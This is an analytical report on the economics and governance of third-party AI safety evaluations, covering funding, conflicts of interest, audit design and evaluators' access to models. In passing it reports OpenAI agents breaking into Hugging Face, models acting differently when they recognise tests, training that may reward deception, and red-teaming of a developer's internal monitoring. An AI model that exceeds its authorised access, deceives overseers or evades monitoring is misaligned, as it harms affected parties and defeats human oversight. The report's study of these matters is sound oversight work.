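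Some actors will pay for a test even if no one else contributes. If Developer A in the example stood to gain $6 million, it would build the test alone and the others would get it free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and suggest that powerful states might be among them. But such a state would choose the tests that matter most to it, which may not cover other countries' languages or the dangers those countries face.

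They also borrow a distinction between three ways in which contributions to a global good can combine:

- With *aggregate effort*, the result depends on the total of what everyone contributes. Common standards for safety assessments are an example.
- With a *weakest link*, the least protected place sets the level of safety for all. Unsafe development anywhere could endanger people everywhere, so every country that develops or deploys AI needs some basic ability to monitor it.
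- With a *single best shot*, one success is enough. If a research group finds a much better way to verify that a system is safe, others can adopt it.

This distinction affects how governments should spend money on testing. Writing a very hard biology test looks like a best-shot problem. One excellent test is more useful than ten mediocre ones, so it makes sense to concentrate the experts in one place. Checking that safeguards work in every language is closer to a weakest-link problem. An attacker can choose the language with the worst protection, so governments should spread the money across languages.

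Blomquist and colleagues object that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility might excuse the few companies and states that create most of the risk, and that companies might invest less if others expect them to share what they learn. Their other objections are that some inputs, such as computing power and skilled staff, are not public goods, and that safety work can also make AI more capable, which makes governments reluctant to share it. They think most testing protocols can be safely separated from work that makes AI more capable, but not evaluations that themselves require sophisticated AI reasoning.

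The objection about responsibility seems the most serious for testing. A pathogen test is valuable to the public only because developers are releasing models that might help people make pathogens. That is a reason for developers to pay for the test, even if someone else has to run it.

### Who should run the tests

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in nine existing regimes for auditing risky products and companies. The regimes cover aviation, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state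 checks the auditors.

They drew a three-step logic from these cases:

1. **How critical is the audit?** This depends on how uncertain the risk is, how much it could harm outsiders, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints.
2. **Who can do it efficiently?** Staff, skills and access to information matter here. If there are many audits and they involve little sensitive information, private firms may be the better choice.
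3. **Which auditor fits?** The answers to the first two steps determine which qualities matter most, and the job goes to an auditor that has them.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. They would leave more to private evaluators under public oversight when a test is "black-box", meaning that the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, and especially when it uses a standard set of questions.

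The nine cases describe what governments do, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether it works. Their ratings are also rough. They scored each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high), using stand-ins such as the length of technical standards for how uncertain a risk is. The average was 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity, 2.43 for aviation and 1.43 for radio devices. Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that runs from a little above radio devices to a little above nuclear cybersecurity. A government can therefore use the logic to decide what to do about a given level of danger, but it has to judge the danger for itself.

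### Who should write the tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* adapts this framework to the job of writing tests. The two papers have three authors in common, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The later one weighs the advantages and drawbacks of its four arrangements:

| Who writes the test | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive; does little to develop outside evaluators |
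| An institute with contractors | Specialist skills, with government oversight | Expensive; takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Several groups can experiment and check each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | Expertise and low cost | Conflict of interest, little oversight |

The paper's summary mentions nine criteria for choosing between them, but its two lists contain only eight. Four concern the risk: the subject expertise required, the need for classified information, the urgency, and the test author's motivation to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skills involved, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works.

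A government would first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, clearance, access or money. It would then choose from the rest whoever can write an effective test quickly and is independent enough for the risk in question. A conflict of interest matters less if the government could easily detect a bad test, so in that case even an AI company may be an acceptable author.

### A biological-weapons test and a flattery test

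A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon is critical on all four of Stein and colleagues' measures. The possible harm to outsiders is enormous, the risk is uncertain, the findings could help an attacker, and a thorough check needs specialists with deep access to the model. A government institute could handle the number of audits because there are few developers to check. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, experts appointed by the government and senior staff from the developer.

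*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* reaches the same answer for writing such a test, because the work may require classified information. But the answer can change with the method, even for the same threat. An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task. If the study uses only unclassified information, the paper proposes that the government fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to write tests that others can verify. Many biology tests don't require a security clearance, including tests of how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work.

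Neither paper covers flattery, but both schemes are easy to apply to it. A simple test is to ask a chatbot factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the answer changes to match that opinion. The questions are harmless, the tester needs only ordinary access, and a second group could repeat the test within days. Stein and colleagues' reasoning would let private evaluators run it under light public oversight. Under the other scheme, the choice of evaluator depends on cost and independence, because almost anyone could write the test. A grant to a university group would be enough, and a company's own test would be acceptable if the company published enough for others to check it.

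The answer is different for studies of what months of flattery do to a lonely or delusional user. Stein and colleagues put studies of how people interact with AI in a separate category. These studies may require data from human trials or anonymised usage records. The developer holds the usage records and might not like what they reveal, so public involvement is more important here, even though the subject has nothing to do with national security.

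Both schemes set out who is suited to a job, but neither ensures that anyone will pay for it. The simple flattery test is cheap enough for an academic to write for a publication. The long study is expensive and has no obvious buyer, so it may not happen without public money.

### The case for and against government production

A government institute has some advantages that private evaluators can't easily match. Its staff can hold security clearances, it doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can compare models from several companies. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies learn by doing audits themselves, while private companies may withhold uncomfortable lessons, as oil companies did with their climate research.

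The American institute, CAISI, showed that a small public body can do this work. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and their agreements with it allowed tests in classified settings.

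The most obvious objection to relying on such bodies is the number of staff they would need. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They scaled the number of public auditors in other industries to the size of the AI industry in 2024, which gave 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity. The wide range shows how crude the method is, and they describe their figures as first approximations.

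CAISI's resources are far below even the middle of that range. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. It also reported that CAISI had some of the best technical staff in Washington, so the difference may be due more to a lack of money and authority than to a lack of skill.

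The second objection is political control, and CAISI's recent history supports it. In April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June, officials told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director resigned after a few months. By November the institute had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

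Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The government has security reasons to withhold some findings about models that can carry out cyberattacks, but it has also been secretive about its procedures. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August and had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

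The halt in publication also affects the economic argument for public funding. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies at taxpayers' expense, but its new findings became a club good, available only to officials and perhaps developers. This excluded customers, academics and other governments, whose benefit from the findings had justified public funding.

The third objection is that governments are slow. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that they lack the speed and technical expertise to regulate AI alone. Fathom has a stake in this conclusion because it campaigns for independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems with a state's approval. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* similarly argues that agencies' caution with public money discourages them from trying unproven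 methods. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that a government institute can keep up once it has staff and agreements in place. Building that capacity is probably the slow part, and Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts the institute can call on at short notice.

These objections apply most strongly to a government that tries to do everything itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* warns that an institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, and CAISI shows that political interference can do similar damage. A government can reduce this risk by paying several outside groups, negotiating access to models on their behalf, and temporarily taking on some of their legal liability. That would work well for flattery tests and much of the unclassified biology testing. It would help less with weapons tests that depend on classified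 information, because few outsiders could take over that work if the institute stopped operating.

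## Who pays outside evaluators, and does payment bias their findings?

Outside evaluators rely on developers' fees, free access to models, donations, government money and private investment. Evidence from other industries shows that auditors report too favourably when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Nobody seems to have tested this experimentally in AI. METR refuses developers' money but still depends on them for access to models.

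### Where the money comes from

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays. Anthropic is paying Faculty, Accenture's AI firm, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

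Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint group, which Anthropic presented as a way to get Accenture's clients using Claude throughout their businesses. A group of evaluators has since published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If a harsh report from Faculty damaged the relationship, Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee.

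Developers also pay outsiders to write tests. In 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for money to build them (Lin, *Anthropic to fund the creation of more reliable AI benchmarks*). Epoch AI, which wrote FrontierMath for OpenAI, aims to charge its industry partners at least as much as a consultancy would, so that it doesn't subsidise them. It spends any profit mainly on public research. Epoch also keeps some of its reserves in AI and chip stocks. One test result would hardly change the value of a diversified portfolio, but Epoch does gain a little when the industry prospers.

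METR accepts access and computing from developers but no fees. It says that it has never taken funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It uses what it describes as a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. METR told CNBC that it took no payment, and its *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which it accepts no compensation. Anthropic is talking to METR and other nonprofits about trying out parts of embedded evaluation at the nonprofits' own expense.

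Donors pay METR's staff instead. In August 2026 METR's *Updates* announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the tax authorities for 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because donors often pay a commitment over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than METR's total recorded contributions for that year. Still, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to at least $1.4 million per person.

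Donations can also fall sharply. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, cites tax filings in which Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and covered it from savings. The filings don't include a reason for the drop. It may only reflect the timing of a few large grants, but an evaluator without savings would have had to close.

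Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute. Some public money also reaches nonprofits. METR, for example, lists the institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. A government-funded evaluator doesn't need to rely on developers' fees, but politicians can interfere with its work, as happened when officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

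Investors and customers fund Vals AI. Its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, and the company announced a $40 million funding round in August. Businesses choosing a model want accurate rankings, which gives Vals AI a reason to provide them. But its investors expect a return, so it needs to grow, and developers are obvious customers. The conflict of interest would be greater if any of the investors also owned shares in a developer.

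### A small circle of funders

The same few foundations, companies and governments fund much of the outside testing that developers cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tested whether this pattern could be due to chance.

A chance-allocation test compares the real pattern of funding with random allocation. This comparison is needed because some concentration would appear even if funders picked evaluators at random. If 20 grants were shared out at random among ten funders, the average would be two each, but at least one funder would probably have four or more. The real funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would predict.

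This result rules out chance, but the same funders and evaluators would keep pairing up even if every grant were made on merit, because few foundations employ people who understand AI testing and few organisations can do it. The paper also covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and it doesn't measure whether findings were biased. The concentration of funding does show that an evaluator who falls out with a funder has few others to turn to.

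### How dependence could bias a finding

An evaluator that sells to developers has few possible customers, so each one matters a great deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that only a few developers take part in outside assessment, all of them voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months, or six models a year. If an evaluator earned $500,000 per model (an invented figure), that client would be worth $3 million a year. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points would then have an expected cost of $600,000 in the first year alone, more than the fee for writing it.

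Payment can bias an evaluator's findings even if the evaluator never lies. It can stop trying to elicit a dangerous capability a day earlier, or write a gentler summary. Concern for its reputation gives it a reason to be strict, because developers have little reason to pay for approval from an evaluator known to be lenient. But reputation discourages leniency only if mistakes are discovered, and a test that misses a one-in-a-thousand danger will usually look sound.

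Refusing fees removes this problem but leaves the need for access. METR could buy tokens for a model that is already on sale, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this reliance influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. For example, METR let companies leave quietly and set a fairly high bar for contesting the redactions they requested.

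Developers seem to tolerate some criticism. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. This is somewhat reassuring, but the public record can't include criticisms that an evaluator decided not to make.

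Bias can also arise without any payment or threat, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that an evaluator's staff may still hold shares from an earlier job at a developer, which they often can't sell for some time, and may later want a job at a company they have assessed. A rule can address the shares, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse one that would keep people off any evaluation of a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. But no such rule can address a shared outlook, and people who trained together and worry about the same dangers are likely to overlook the same ones.

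This kind of bias can favour the developer in less obvious ways. Someone who joined an evaluation organisation out of fear of AI may be too quick to see danger, and a developer may not mind. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have been good at using mildly frightening test results to their own advantage, which makes evaluators look like collaborators. A report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking is also evidence to customers that it's a very good programmer. So a biased evaluator might exaggerate a model's capabilities while judging its safeguards too leniently.

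### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Some critics think philanthropic money is compromised too, because many donors have links to Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this case in detail. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has provided an estimated 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board, and SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first.

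The article is careless in places. It gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending both on AI safety and on all causes, and these can't both be right. But Karnofsky and others have been open about these relationships, and the dispute is about whether those ties affect anyone's findings.

The article's writers found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. They also acknowledge that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score several times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. These reductions are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because Anthropic stayed in first place throughout, and someone with a stake in the company gains if it looks safer than its rivals, whatever the absolute scores. Anthropic may, however, deserve to be first.

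METR tries to keep its distance from funders with conflicts of interest. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR has since sought donors outside Open Philanthropy's circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. Its rule against donations from developers' employees excludes some of the donors with the strongest conflicts of interest. However, the rule as METR summarises it doesn't mention investors, and METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also backs. The fund is one of many donors, so it would be a stretch to infer any influence from this connection.

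The problem may grow, because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates could come to $37.8 billion. They haven't named recipients. METR would have to refuse a direct gift from any of them while they work at Anthropic, but their money would be harder to trace if it passed through a pooled fund.

A direct test for this kind of bias would compare how evaluators with and without such donors rate the same models. Little data exists for this comparison because two parties seldom publish scores for the same model on the same test. The claim that these donors have compromised evaluators is therefore unproven, but the evaluators can't easily disprove it.

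### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that payment arrangements change what auditors report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial of a different system. Of the 473 factories in the trial, about half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

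- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it didn't. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

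Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the incentives, rather than the honesty of particular auditors, caused the improvement.

The closest parallel in AI is Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, where the company being examined chose the evaluator and pays it. The Gujarat trial is less informative about METR. The researchers stopped factories from choosing their auditors as well as from paying them, whereas METR has given up only the payment, and a developer can still decide whether to invite it back. Because the trial changed several things together, it can't show how much good refusing fees alone would do.

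AI evaluations also differ from pollution audits in ways that make the remedy harder to copy. A technician can check an auditor's reading by putting a second probe in the chimney. Rerunning an AI test would likewise catch a false score, but no instrument measures the danger that the score is meant to reflect. Factories also cleaned up because an honest report could lead to penalties from a regulator, while an AI developer often faces no penalty after an honest but unfavourable report.

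It would also be wrong to assume that AI evaluators falsify results at anything like the rate Gujarat's auditors did. Those auditors did cheap, routine work that few people read, while METR's reports get close attention from researchers eager to find mistakes. However, subtler kinds of leniency are harder for readers to spot.

### Ratings that the seller pays for

Credit ratings are the other standard warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those grades, and the ratings collapsed along with the housing market.

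This history alone doesn't prove that the payments were to blame, because the agencies might have honestly misjudged the housing market. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) offers a cleaner comparison from the 1970s, when the agency Moody's already charged the companies that issued bonds but its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings to the same bonds. When it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. This wasn't a randomised trial, but both agencies were rating the same bonds, so the bonds themselves can't easily explain the difference.

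Credit ratings are in one respect a better analogy than pollution readings. Like many safety evaluations, a rating is a judgement about an unlikely future event, so years can pass before anyone can tell that it was too generous. Developers can also shop around more easily than banks could, since they can often leave a disappointing evaluation out of their system cards.

On the other hand, banks needed a high rating because many investors wouldn't buy without one. Few customers insist on a particular evaluator's approval before they use a model, so developers currently have little reason to seek a lenient evaluator. That will change where the law requires an audit, as Illinois will for large developers from 2028. Developers will then have to hire an auditor, and if they can choose their own, they will have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

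### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

One way to avoid this is to make developers pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a version in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute, for instance, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long, and give them a protected way to report interference.

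The contributions would grow automatically as developers spent more. But the plan relies on companies to join voluntarily and on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, to provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its assessor could stop contributing.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their proposal is for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the state-approved private bodies that Fathom campaigns for, and it separates the jobs that a developer now does when it hires an evaluator. One body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and hand out the assignments, with no developer or IVO involved in running it. An evaluation would go through these steps:

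1. The administrator invites bids, and each interested IVO submits a plan for the evaluation.
2. A committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules discards bids that fall short on expertise, security or staffing, and only then compares prices.
3. If several IVOs qualify, the committee uses rotation or open competition to choose among them.
4. The developer can object that the chosen IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
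5. The administrator pays in stages as the IVO completes the work it planned, whatever the result.

Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, because a bounty would replace one bias with another. The administrator wouldn't see the findings. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block that work. The oversight body would re-examine a random selection of finished evaluations, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

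They support the design with examples from other fields. American drug companies pay fees that fund the regulator's review of their products, which shows that an industry can pay for scrutiny without choosing who does it. Britain's financial regulator can appoint a reviewer and bill the firm under review, which is closer to what they propose. Their main American model, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is a weaker precedent because it oversees auditors, and the public companies that must fund it still hire their own auditors. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, through a trust that Meta can't take back. The trust began with $130 million for six years, but only Meta can add money when it runs low.

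All four authors hold positions at the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations in their field would gain from a compulsory fund. But their argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and the Gujarat results support its main elements: assignment by a third party, payment from a pool, and random checks.

The practical difficulties are more serious. Random or rotating assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. If only two organisations can run a demanding biology test, the committee has little to decide, and both will soon know the developers well. The administrator would also be a tempting target for political pressure, since a government that can stop its own institute from publishing could also pressure whoever awards the contracts. Paying an evaluator does not guarantee it access to the developer, so a law that creates a fund would have to guarantee access as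 well.

### Do evaluators mainly serve the developers?

Some critics reject outside evaluation however it is funded. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators do developers' testing with charitable and public money and get almost nothing in return. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and suggests that donors fund ControlAI instead.

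The essay argues that evaluations can prevent harm only if failing them has consequences, and its author knows of no release that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed. It also argues that evaluations reverse the burden of proof. Because leading experts have warned of human extinction, the author thinks developers should have to show that their work is safe, whereas evaluators let them carry on until someone demonstrates a danger. Finally, the essay argues that evaluators aren't independent, because they rely on developers for access and share staff with them. Unnamed insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise AI companies in public without losing that access.

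The argument based on where staff used to work is the weakest. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the UK institute's chief technology officer led a governance team at OpenAI. But a commenter on the essay replied that financial regulators also hire from the banks they oversee, because few other people understand the business. The commenter thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism, and METR's account of how it handled redactions supports that view.

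The best answer to the essay came from another reader, who pointed out that a law restricting AI companies needs some means of enforcement, and is easier to pass if competent evaluators already exist. Legislators then only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. American drug regulation grew in a similar way. Manufacturers didn't have to prove that their products were safe and effective until 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, and that requirement built on earlier laws. The Illinois audit requirement suggests that something similar may be starting in AI, although a compulsory audit doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model that does badly.

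This answer works only if evaluations make such laws more likely. They could have the opposite effect if politicians take testing as a sign that the problem is under control, or if the public gets used to alarming results. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The essay's complaint about free labour is easier to address. METR protects its independence by refusing fees, but donors then bear costs that some of the world's richest companies would otherwise pay. A compulsory pooled fund would make those companies pay without letting them choose who examines them.

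## Who decides what outside evaluators may see and say?

Developers mostly decide, because nobody outside the company can examine an unreleased model or internal records without its consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the public rarely sees the contracts. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. In the autumn of 2026, evaluators and developers argued publicly over these terms. Some evaluators gained the right to tell readers that a developer had withheld or removed material, but not the right to publish the withheld or removed material.

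### What each side wants to keep private

An evaluator may need the training data, the rules the developer used to reward the model, and results from models that aren't on sale to judge whether training has taught a model to deceive its overseers. A rival company would want the same information. Someone who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this leads to arguments and redactions.

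*Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI systems, defines the difficulty more exactly. Let P be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R the information that the evaluator requires. A "privacy problem" exists when some information belongs to both sets:

R ∩ P ≠ ∅.

An evaluator and a developer face a "mutual privacy problem" when each needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, a developer may ask to see an evaluator's biology questions to check that a bad score isn't a marking error, while the evaluator may want to search the developer's training data for similar questions. Each has a good reason to refuse, since the developer could train on the questions and the evaluator could leak the data. The evaluator may also need assurance that the information the developer provides is accurate, which can be harder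 to provide than the information itself.

Developers also worry that evaluators who work inside the company will take its secrets to a rival. Reuters reported that the two sides had discussed having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If such a ban covered whole organisations, METR could not have worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, and few others could have taken its place.

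### Levels of access

Evaluators with the least access send prompts and read answers through the public interface, like any other customer. Some developers also let outsiders test models before release, as OpenAI has done since GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and let some teams use their own methods.

These evaluators still see only the model's inputs and outputs. If a dangerous request fails, they may not know whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. With "grey box" access, an evaluator also knows something about how the system works and can test its layers of protection more directly.

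Deeper access includes the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The companies in METR's risk exercise of early 2026 provided this for their most capable internal models. Some evaluators also study a model's internal calculations, which is called interpretability, or compare checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a bad behavior appeared, and so which part of the training probably caused it.

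Evaluators can learn things from a company's records and staff that they can't learn by prompting a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal use of the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. A company can't easily tailor a document that it wrote for another purpose before the review began. It has time to choose its words when it answers in writing, while an interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

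An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can combine all of these. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, for three main reasons. First, a model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

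Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion. Its first two points are still hard to dispute, because a test of a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during training and can't examine procedures. The third is less decisive, because an embedded evaluator who can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work may still misread the evidence.

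### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole organisation.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice in AI when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all advanced AI.
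- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** aren't yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working on its code. An auditor at a low level might accept the company's description of its monitoring and test whether the software detects bad behaviour. An auditor at a higher level would also compare the monitoring records with other records of which agents had run. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need some way to know that nobody had deleted an agent's entries from both sets of records.

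According to the paper, the amount of access should depend on the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for. To protect secrets, the paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that the auditors can't see. The drawback of the second method is that the auditors would have to trust the summary.

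Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organisations could gain work from its proposals. The levels are still useful for judging what an audit has established, because they separate the auditor's skill from its dependence on the company. Even excellent researchers can't rule out that the evidence is misleading if they see only what the company selects.

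### The Hugging Face report

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July break-in at Hugging Face, but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that they noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' activity and received a more complete set only on the last visit. Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI held back the transcripts deliberately, but if the investigators had kept to two days, they would have worked from a less complete record.

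The investigators also had more material than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having much worse judgment than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong. More access would not have solved this problem without more time or staff.

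OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. However, they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

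The pressure on the investigators affects how much readers can infer from the report's tone. Readers can see when a passage is blacked out and be more cautious, but they can't see where the investigators chose a milder word. The investigators deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell from the disclosure how much the pressure changed the report.

A separate exercise that summer had stricter publication terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the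 redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### September's promises and October's negotiations

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, and the company said they should have "editorial independence".

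OpenAI gave more detail on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company would want time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and might request redactions. OpenAI also wanted evaluators to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, including the assumptions behind each argument and the remaining risk. Evaluators would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff had followed its conditions, and whether the training rewards deception.

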